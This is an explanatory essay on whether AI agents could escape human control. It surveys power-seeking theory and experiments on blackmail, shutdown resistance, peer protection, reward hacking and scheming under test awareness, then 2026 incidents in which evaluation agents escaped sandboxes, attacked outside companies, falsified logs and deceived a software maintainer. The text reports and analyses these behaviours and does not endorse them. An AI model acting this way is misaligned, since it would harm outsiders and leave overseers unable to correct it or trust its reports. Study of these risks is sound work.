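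Erdil and Barnett expect AI to speed up science mainly by automating the work around it, such as building the infrastructure that experiments rely on. A richer economy can also afford more laboratories and trials. On that view, giving up general-purpose agents would delay cures even if a predictor supplied every idea. Narrow machines could do some of the supporting work, but nobody knows how much of the delay they would prevent. This matters a great deal to Bengio's case, because the number of lives lost by doing without agents depends on it.

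## What theory and laboratory experiments say about agents escaping control

Doing without general-purpose agents would probably delay some cures, so the case for doing without them depends on how likely they are to escape control. Researchers have studied this risk in theory by asking what an agent with almost any goal would have reason to do. They have also put existing models in invented situations and counted how often the models misbehaved.

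### From goals to instrumental goals

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, whatever their makers built them to do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain intermediate goals, called instrumental goals, would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. An agent that books flights can't book any after someone switches it off, so it has a reason to keep running even though nobody gave it a goal of survival. Acquiring money, computing power and information would also help with many different goals.

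In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that instrumental convergence falls well short of predicting a catastrophe. An agent may have many goals, possibly including respect for people's wishes, and a catastrophe would ruin many of the things it might be trying to achieve. To predict disaster, one must also assume that the agent cares little about human welfare or that its other goals usually outweigh that concern. Such an agent would already be seriously misaligned, so instrumental convergence explains why a misaligned agent would be dangerous but not how likely developers are to build one.

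### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alexander Turner and colleagues stated the idea mathematically in 2021. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward, and always takes the route with the highest total reward. They defined seeking power as keeping options open, and asked what share of all possible ways to assign the rewards would make a power-seeking route the best one.

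Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown or enter a corridor with nine rooms, and will stay for good wherever it ends up. If someone assigns the rewards at random and treats all ten outcomes alike, each is equally likely to be the best. Then

chance that shutdown is best = 1 ÷ (1 + number of other outcomes) = 1 ÷ 10

With 999 rooms, the chance of shutdown falls to 1 in 1,000. Even an agent with no hostility avoids shutdown, because shutdown is only one of many outcomes.

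In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar connected this result to training. They assumed that training fixes what an agent values in the situations it has met but not in others, and that all sets of values consistent with the training are equally likely. If one of these sets makes shutdown the best choice in a new situation, swapping the value of shutdown with the value of a room the agent can keep returning to produces another set that fits the training equally well. With the swapped values, an agent that cares enough about distant rewards will avoid shutdown. Each extra room allows another swap, so the share of agents that accept shutdown approaches zero as the number of rooms grows.

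The proofs are sound, but their assumptions don't fit trained networks well. Turner's result is about most conceivable rewards, and developers don't choose rewards at random. A 2022 sequel dropped the requirement that the agent choose perfectly, but its result still came from counting possible settings of the agent. Krakovna and Kramar's assumption implies that training teaches an agent nothing about unfamiliar situations. As Thorstad points out, an agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes would then be no less likely to steal an albino snake. Real networks do apply lessons from training to new cases, although sometimes they apply the wrong ones, as the agent did when it kept returning to where the coin used to be. The theorems can't be used to determine which lessons a network has learned about shutdown.

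In a related 2024 result, Elliott Thornley proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers what would happen if it kept running will reliably try to stop people from pressing its off switch. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down is also evidence that something is wrong. Suppose that finishing a task is worth 100 points to an agent, a disaster is worth −100,000, and stopping is worth 0. If the agent puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000, carrying on is worth about 90 points. If an urgent request raises its estimate to 1 in 100, carrying on is worth −901 points, so the agent stops. But this works only if the agent and people agree on what counts as a disaster. An agent that gave the disaster no weight would still expect 99 points from carrying on.

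### Planners with a reason to take over their reward

*Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* in 2024 by Michael Cohen, Bengio and three colleagues, considers an agent that plans over long periods, far better than people can, to get as much reward as possible. Because people control the reward and may withhold it, the agent has a strong incentive to remove them from the process and secure the reward itself if it has the opportunity. This argument doesn't depend on picking goals at random.

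How strong the incentive is depends on how far ahead the agent plans and how likely it is to succeed. Imagine an agent that earns 90% of the maximum reward each day by obeying. Taking control would cost it ten days of reward and then bring the full amount every day, but if the attempt failed, people would switch it off and it would get nothing. Taking control pays if

chance of success × (days planned ahead − 10) > 0.9 × days planned ahead

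That holds for any agent planning more than 190 days ahead if its chance of success is 95%, but it never holds if the chance is 50%. An agent could therefore behave well for years and then turn against people once it became capable enough, without any change in its goal.

The argument applies to an agent that actually plans to maximise its future reward. Training with rewards might instead produce a system with habits that happened to earn reward, or one that aims to complete its tasks for their own sake. Current training tasks are also short by comparison. Cohen and his co-authors were writing about future systems, and proposed barring developers from building sufficiently capable planners of this kind.

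### Imitation and reward as causes

Bengio traces misbehaviour in existing agents to both stages of their training. The human writing that models imitate in pretraining is full of characters trying to survive and keep control of their lives. Reinforcement learning favours whatever actions earn reward, and a larger model trained for longer searches for those actions more effectively. The two causes lead to different expectations:

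| Behaviour | If the cause is imitation | If the cause is reward for outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting shutdown | More likely when the situation resembles a human struggle to survive | More likely when shutdown would prevent the agent from finishing its task |
| Protecting another AI | Likely, because people protect others like themselves | Likely only if the other AI is useful |
| Cheating on a test | More likely when others seem to be doing it | More likely when cheating has earned reward in training |
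| Change as models improve | No clear trend | More effective misbehaviour, unless training discourages it |

Wiblin was surprised that Bengio put so much weight on imitation when companies deliberately train models to pursue goals. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he worries about both. He thought reward could not easily explain why an AI would protect other AIs, since it was unclear how the AI doing so would benefit. By September he was also arguing that reward-seeking leads agents to collaborate when their goals overlap. So even an AI protecting other AIs may not show whether imitation or reward-seeking is the cause.

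### Experiments on blackmail and shutdown

The best-known experiment is Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), which gave 16 models the role of an email agent at a fictional company. The agent could read all the company's messages and send its own without approval. In the main version, its instructions were to promote American interests. The emails revealed that the company was moving away from that goal, that an executive would replace the agent that day with a system that had the opposite aim, and that the executive was having an affair. The researchers ran each model 100 times and counted how often it used the affair to blackmail the executive.

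They then separated the two pressures. One version kept the threat of replacement but gave the agent no goal that conflicted with the company's. Another kept the conflict but guaranteed that the agent would stay in place, and tested whether it would leak confidential documents to a competitor. Results for five of the models were:

| Model | Blackmail, with threat and conflict | Blackmail, with threat only | Leaking, with conflict only |
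|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |

When the models faced neither the threat nor the conflict, none blackmailed anyone, and the only leak came from a Llama model in a single run. Something about the threat or the conflict therefore caused the behaviour.

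The models differed in ways that suggest different causes. GPT-4.1 blackmailed the executive when replacement endangered its assigned goal but never when it had no such goal, as the theory of instrumental goals predicts. Claude Opus 4 usually resorted to blackmail even when the emails said its successor would have the same priorities. An agent that cared only about those priorities would have had little reason to object, so imitation of human self-preservation looks like a better explanation. But models sometimes wrote that they could not verify the emails' claim about the successor, and Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes.

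Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would let people switch them off in the middle of a task. As Thorstad describes it, they gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer more problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the models were instructed to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the researchers told it that this instruction took priority over all others.

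Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. It also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown was meant to wipe them and install a more capable system. If a drive to survive had caused the resistance, that news should have made it worse. More likely, the models were trying to finish the task and had received conflicting instructions. Even without a drive to survive, an agent that keeps working when people want it to stop is hard to control.

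### Agents that protect and copy one another

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), by a team led by Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether eight models would protect other models from shutdown. Each had to assess another model or manage its files, and doing the job faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown. The researchers told each model about its past dealings with this "peer" but never told it to protect the peer.

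All eight models sometimes protected a peer model by inflating its scores, interfering with its shutdown or trying to copy it elsewhere. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Flash disabled its peer's shutdown in 99.7% of trials when the two had worked well together. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused openly and argued that its peer deserved an appeal. The models protected even uncooperative peers, though less often.

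Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of runs when it knew of a peer and in 1% when it did not. An agent that protects itself only to finish a task has the same reason to do so when it is alone, so the difference looks more like imitation of human loyalty. Song told Kahn that her team did not know the cause. Role-play is another possible explanation, and so is safety training that taught the models too broad an idea of harm.

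In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid studied a less dramatic kind of misbehaviour in much more detail. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and registered the plans in advance so that nobody could choose the hypotheses to fit the results. Each agent had a programming problem with a faulty test. The agent could write correct code and fail the test, report the fault, or break the rules by writing code designed only to pass.

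When agents running an OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced most of the difference to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record but not the sentence.

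Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats helped, but many agents still copied them. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing one in the record, nearly always labelled as rejected. A rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass, and no honest solution could pass.

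Vaid also put one cheating agent into each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, 11% of agents cheated in the next round and 30% three rounds later. Warnings from honest agents kept that figure to 12%. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the tests it took, and reported the fault in all 84 runs in which it could see an accepted cheat.

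Vaid's agents were cheating on a programming test, not trying to escape, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. But the result matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's plan to have AI systems check one another, because the agents read each other's work and failed together. Testing each model alone would have missed most of the problem.

### The comparison with talking chimpanzees

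Twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute think this field risks repeating a mistake made in the 1960s and 1970s, when scientists tried to teach apes sign language (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025, *Lessons from a Chimp*). A chimpanzee named Washoe seemed to invent a phrase when she saw a swan and signed "water bird". Excitement about the research faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

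Summerfield and colleagues criticise research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend. They say it relies on anecdotes, lacks proper controls and has no clear theory of what would count as evidence. They also object to describing models as having beliefs and intentions, because a language model can play a character without having that character's beliefs or intentions, as an actor does when playing a gangster.

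They argue that some of the alarm comes from how an experiment is framed. A model told to finish a task no matter what, and also to shut itself down, may do either. It could be similarly confused if told to recommend one dessert and then told that another was better, but nobody would consider that a threat to humanity.

Much of this criticism applies to the blackmail study. Anthropic wrote the scenario so that harm seemed to be the only way for the agent to succeed, and repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often. It acknowledged that putting the affair and the shutdown so close together may have encouraged the model to connect them. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the rates about how often an ordinary office agent would blackmail anyone, and Anthropic did not claim otherwise. It reported no known cases outside the laboratory at the time.

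The complaint about controls is less fair to this study, which also tested the scenario without the threat, without the conflict, and without either. Contrived scenarios can also be useful for testing a developer's claims. If a developer believes that safety training has ruled out blackmail, one clear case can disprove that, even though it doesn't show how often blackmail would occur in real use.

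A model that misbehaves because it is playing a role can still do harm if it has a real company's passwords, since the emails it sends reach real people. But the role-play explanation matters for predicting when a model will misbehave. If a model misbehaves because a situation reads like a thriller, its behaviour should depend on the wording and vary from one situation to the next. A model with a stable hidden goal would misbehave wherever doing so served the goal, and could keep working towards it for months.

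### Experiments with less prompting

Later researchers tried to remove the features that critics had blamed. According to Kahn, a Google DeepMind study from March 2026 found that models almost never schemed to save themselves when their prompts didn't stress the importance of their goal. Song said her own prompts had not stressed it either, so such language can't explain why her models protected their peers.

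In another project, Google researchers used an AI to simulate 17 workplace situations and let a Gemini model act in them. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* (2026) reports misbehaviour in about 2–3% of these simulations when the simulating AI only observed, and up to 8% when it tried to provoke misbehaviour. The researchers also examined a case in which Gemini had to summarise a budget that recommended replacing it. Deleting one sentence about wiping the model reduced the rate of sabotage from 6.2% to 0.2%. They attributed most of the misbehaviour to the model playing along with fiction and pursuing assigned goals too eagerly. This eagerness seemed to grow with capability.

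In the discussion of the results, one of the researchers called the sensitivity to wording a form of misalignment in itself, because people will never manage to avoid every phrase that triggers the problem.

Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues ran the most realistic of these tests in *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (2026). A honeypot is a trap that looks like an ordinary opportunity. The researchers gave Gemini models real programming tasks from Google's own safety research, some of which involved code that monitors models like Gemini. A model with hidden goals could have used these tasks to weaken its own oversight. Without special prompting, none of the three models tried to do this. The researchers also tested 10 prompts that encouraged the models to think about their situation or pursue goals, but didn't give them a hidden goal. Only two of these prompts led to scheming,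 and only in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

By contrast, when *From 8B to Frontier* (2026) repeated Anthropic's older scenarios with 22 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro blackmailed the executive in 95% of runs. A model can therefore fail nearly every time in a staged emergency but never in realistic tasks. The lack of failures in realistic tasks is strong evidence against the idea that Gemini already has a stable drive to escape control. It is weaker evidence about how Gemini would act in an emergency, since those tasks did not threaten the model.

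In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) again used staged situations, this time to test newer models. In one, an agent at an AI company had objected to an experiment and its managers had overruled it. Each of 12 models faced this situation 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs, though all of them sometimes blocked or changed the work without permission and then told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of its 20 runs. Open interference is safer than hidden interference because people can still correct the agent, but in both cases the agent has put its own judgement above its managers' judgement.

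### What happens when a model recognises a test

The newest models do much better on the original scenarios. In *From 8B to Frontier*, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 blackmailed nobody, even when told that no human would review their actions. DeepSeek V3.2 resorted to blackmail in 94% of runs. The zero rates may show that training can remove the behaviour. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also blackmailed nobody, identified the scenario as a test, so it might behave differently in a situation it does not identify as a test.

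Anthropic had found a reason for concern when it asked Claude Opus 4 to decide whether it was in a test before acting. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs that it called real and 6.5% of those that it called a test. Leaving out the runs in which it gave no verdict, it called about a quarter of them real, which gives

overall rate = 0.25 × 55.1% + 0.75 × 6.5% ≈ 19%

If a later model behaved identically in each case but called only 1% of the runs real, its overall rate would be about 7%. The developer would seem to have removed nearly two thirds of the problem, but the model would only have become better at recognising tests. The true effect could be smaller, because what a model writes about its situation may not drive its behaviour.

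Recognising a test can also make results look worse than they should. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* found that Gemini usually behaved better when it suspected a test, but sometimes misbehaved because it thought the test was measuring how well it could deceive. In the experiment by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged more than any other model and also wrote most often that it might be in a test. It hid its interference in 7 of the 12 runs where it wrote this and 4 of the 8 where it did not, too small a difference to show whether it misbehaved because it thought it was being tested.

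In *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* (2025), Apollo Research expected this problem to grow, since the most capable models increasingly realise when they are being evaluated. Cohen and his co-authors think testing is unlikely to reveal the danger in a sufficiently capable planner. Such an agent would have reason to behave well until it had a real chance to take control, and a test that gave it that chance would be too dangerous to run.

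Today's models are not such planners, so better tests can still help. In the honeypot study, Gemini seldom wrote that it was in a test, and when it did, it was usually because of prompts the researchers had added. Asking a model to pick the test out of a pair of transcripts would probably reveal more suspicion, but that is easier than recognising a test while taking it.

Even a realistic test can miss rare failures. If a model misbehaves in none of 200 independent runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. If a company's agents carried out a million tasks a day and one task in a thousand offered a similar temptation, a 1.5% rate would mean 15 cases of misbehaviour a day.

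## What the agent incidents of 2026 show

Laboratory experiments can't settle how an agent would behave if its victims were real. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each found that agents they were testing had attacked real people or companies. The agents were taking cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can hack, and the testers hadn't intended them to harm anyone outside the exercise.

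### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face, where people share AI models and data, were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. Each one requires an agent to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret piece of text called a flag. Some of the exercises are impossible, and OpenAI later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898.

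OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once and intended each to work alone. On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible exercise noticed that it could leave messages in a software store that all the agents used, and posted a request for help. Within hours more than 50 agents were posting there. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident from OpenAI's offices for the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents had used this message board by 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model and the rest on the public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

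The agents got in by combining login credentials left exposed online with several previously unknown security flaws. Hugging Face recorded 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). But by 12 July the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face servers and had copied some private data.

Fortune reported that OpenAI did not know any of this was happening. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the intrusion three days later, without knowing whose agents they were.

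Agents then turned back to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had full administrator access to a cluster of its research computers. That day, a security alert about unusual use of credentials finally led to an investigation. OpenAI began stopping the tests and quarantined the internal model. The next day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, and on 21 July it announced its involvement.

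There had been earlier signs. Agents in training had been leaving one another messages since May, and one of OpenAI's teams saw some of this late that month. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage in the software store. The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board, which their staff erased by accident while rebuilding the store. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

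### What the agents were after

The agents worked out how to calculate the flags within hours of setting up the board. But some had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that a second check would look through their records to see whether they had used the intended flaw. They searched Hugging Face mainly for information about how this check worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so an agent could have passed without the attack by submitting the flag it already had.

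Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour:

| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Infrastructure or credentials that might be useful in general | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
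| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. This counts against the idea that the agents were trying to escape or wanted to hurt Hugging Face. They also showed little sign of a drive to survive. Some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, or end their run, because the results might help the other agents.

But a modest motive doesn't limit the harm an agent can do. These agents broke into a company because it might have had something useful on its servers, and the same reasoning could lead agents to break into a hospital or a bank. The 66 agents interested in general-purpose access also fit the theory of instrumental goals, since credentials help with many tasks.

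Many agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and a few refused to join. One that continued the attack wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agents did observe some limits. When one proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the idea, calling it manipulation of a real person, and the email was never sent. But in about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

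The agents also developed ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain successful attempts. All the successful attempts found were small tests. The agents reasoned about fooling the automatic scorer and very rarely about hiding from people, but a falsified record would also mislead anyone who relied on it.

Wijk and colleagues' account of the motives is provisional. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running that model had joined the attack. They also had no time to check the classifications in detail. OpenAI limited the inquiry almost entirely to the week ending 13 July and excluded the questions of how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of such incidents to cover both questions.

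### Incidents at Anthropic and the AI Security Institute

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own, and it later found a fourth. Its evaluations told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic describes what happened:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library that programmers install from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
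- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts but stopped when it recognised that they were real. In most reruns from similar points, it carried on.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

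Each agent worked alone, and Anthropic found no attempts to conceal evidence. Anthropic first called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they had reached was a simulation. It then tested that explanation by restarting Mythos 5 from points in the original run and editing the evidence it saw. When the evidence made a simulation less plausible, the model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but its actions barely changed. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever conclusion let it continue. The motives reported in the Hugging Face case are also based on what agents wrote, which is a reason to treat them with caution.

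AISI's incident involved people more directly. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute deliberately gave agents internet access for a hacking exercise. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used several invented identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Its security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within an hour.

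This case is harder to attribute to an impossible exercise. A mistake in some prompts led agents to conclude that they had to go beyond the task, but others went beyond it even when they had what they needed to solve it properly. The agent's deception of a real person also went further than anything Wijk and colleagues found in the Hugging Face attack. AISI has not established when the agents recognised that they were dealing with the real world.

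### Whether such incidents are becoming more common

More incidents came to light in 2026 partly because people started looking for them. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed January's Opus 4.6 incident. The company found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. A count by disclosure date would show a sudden rise in July and August, even though one of those incidents was half a year old.

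Reporting can also understate the number of incidents. A company that never searches its records has no incidents to report, and one that finds something embarrassing has a reason not to disclose it. All the cases here come from three organisations that chose to publish, so the total is a minimum.

Rates are also hard to interpret because they depend on which runs are counted. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,000, or about one in 23,500. At AISI, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35, and the five other models in none of 44. In all of AISI's runs, the model had open internet access and a difficult task, while Anthropic counted every transcript in which it thought the model might have reached the internet.

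Giving successive models the same test is a better way to find a trend, and the results so far differ between developers. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly writing that the situation was simulated, so the improvement may not carry over to real systems. OpenAI's models seem to be getting worse. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned software supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

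### Loss of control, cheating or poor security

People have read the incidents in three main ways, which lead to different expectations about more capable agents:

| Reading | Evidence for it | What it leaves unexplained | What it predicts for more capable agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early loss of control | OpenAI did not know for days what its agents were doing | Once people noticed, they stopped the agents fairly easily | Agents will go unnoticed for longer and be harder to stop |
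| Reward hacking at scale | Of the exercises discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved | Agents gave up their own chances to help others | Cheating will become more elaborate unless training stops rewarding it |
| Security failure | Monitoring was missing and OpenAI overlooked early signs | Why the agents attacked outsiders once they could | Incidents will stop if isolation improves faster than hacking ability |

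None of the incidents was a loss of control by the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, because people could stop the agents. OpenAI calls the episode a "warning shot". The agents depended on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could switch them off. That is reassuring, but the attack had already lost most of its participants by accident before anyone intervened.

Reward hacking best explains why the agents kept trying. OpenAI examined a training run that had contributed to the internal model and found that agents searched their surroundings for hidden files and scoring code increasingly often as the run went on. Training then reinforced this behaviour. But reward-seeking alone does not explain why an agent would ruin its own score to help others. OpenAI suspects that the cooperation carried over from exercises in which it had trained agents to work as a team. The agents also picked up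 goals from one another, much as the agents in Vaid's experiments copied cheating.

The case for a security failure is also strong. OpenAI found that its models compromised infrastructure in ExploitGym less than a hundredth as often when they had the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. It also says that its current monitors, which read the models' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That claim partly reflects hindsight, because OpenAI used the incident to improve its monitoring. Anthropic's result is a reason not to rely on this kind of monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. When Anthropic hid the model's reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

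Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four of its incidents. Kapoor and Narayanan made a similar argument about OpenAI's. They are probably right about these cases, but OpenAI had tested its sandbox and the agents still found a way out. If developers rely on isolation alone for safety, they will have to keep strengthening it to stay ahead of agents that keep getting better at hacking.

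### What current models could do if they tried

The incidents show that some agents will attack outsiders without permission. AISI separately tested part of how much damage they could do by telling models to attack a simulated company network called Zero Energy. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that AISI had the network's design reviewed for security and did not deliberately add a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised it. In April, AISI had reported the first success by any model on a much smaller and weakly defended network.

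GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so its true success rate on this network is at least about 78%, at 95% confidence. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The model had advantages that an attacker might not. AISI had switched off its safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up mistake gave it a head start. Even so, Britain's cyber security agency told organisations to reassess their resilience, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

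Results on real software and hardware are less extreme. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved 39% of hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult category.

Testing agents one at a time may also understate what a group can do. GPT-5.6 Sol could not get through the Zero Energy network, but agents running it and an internal model of similar scale got into Hugging Face by sharing everything they learned. The comparison is loose, because the two networks differ and the internal model was unusually persistent. Still, Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents on the board achieved things a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. Nobody has published findings on what hundreds of cooperating Astra agents could do.

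A lasting loss of control would require more abilities than breaking into a network. Zero Energy did not test whether an agent could copy itself elsewhere or stay hidden, and the July agents were far from discreet. Mythos 5's attempt to register an email address hints at how an agent might get past the practical obstacles. The agent needed a phone number and tried to pay for one with other people's payment credentials and with cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email service that didn't require one.

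### Legal consequences

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). Reuters (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December. The Commission had already asked the companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If they are right, the Act may not cover the testing in which all of these incidents took place.

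## Whether agents trained by present methods can be made safe

Better isolation would probably have kept the agents of July 2026 out of Hugging Face, but it would not have changed what they were trying to do. Developers rely mainly on further training to change what agents try to do, and they have begun to check the result by looking at what happens inside a model. Researchers have also proposed two changes to reinforcement learning. One would stop agents from learning long schemes that nobody understands, and the other would make them indifferent to when people shut them down.

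### Training agents on written principles

People can't rate everything a model does, so developers also have another AI system rate its behavior against a written list of principles. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that this can work even when the rater and the model it rates start out as copies of the same network. That makes the method cheap, but the two may also miss the same problems.

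OpenAI's deliberative alignment method teaches the model the principles themselves and trains it to reason about them before it acts. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, which tested whether the method reduces covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to a task. In tests unlike those used in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

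That is roughly a thirtyfold improvement, though some serious failures remained. The true improvement may be smaller, because the models often recognised that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition made covert actions rarer.

More than a year later, progress is uneven. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra did, and scored about the same on most other alignment tests. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. The models' system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), adds that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that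 read its reasoning.

Failing to mention a missing file is a small fault, but it misleads the user about the work, which the 2025 training was meant to prevent. If a newer model can become less honest in this way while improving elsewhere, developers can't assume that more capable models will be more honest.

Agents can also do harm without hiding anything. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, recount a case that ABC News reported in August. An Australian asked an agent running Claude whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by removing the person at the front of the queue. The user immediately told the agent to undo the change, but it could not. The agent had misjudged whose permission it needed, and nobody can write a principle for every situation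 of this kind.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Training adjusts a model according to its behaviour, but a model can behave well for the wrong reasons. Interpretability researchers look for the reasons inside the network, where each word the model processes produces a long list of numbers. In one technique, they show the model many examples of honesty and dishonesty, record the numbers, and find a pattern that distinguishes the two. They can then watch for that pattern during real work, or subtract it to change what the model does. In another technique, they train a separate network to split the numbers into many simpler patterns, each ideally corresponding to one concept.

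Anthropic's interpretability team originally hoped to explain neural networks fully. On 3 December 2026 Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that, because this had proved difficult, the team was shifting towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. The team has had more success translating models' internal activity into ordinary text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools. The team says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

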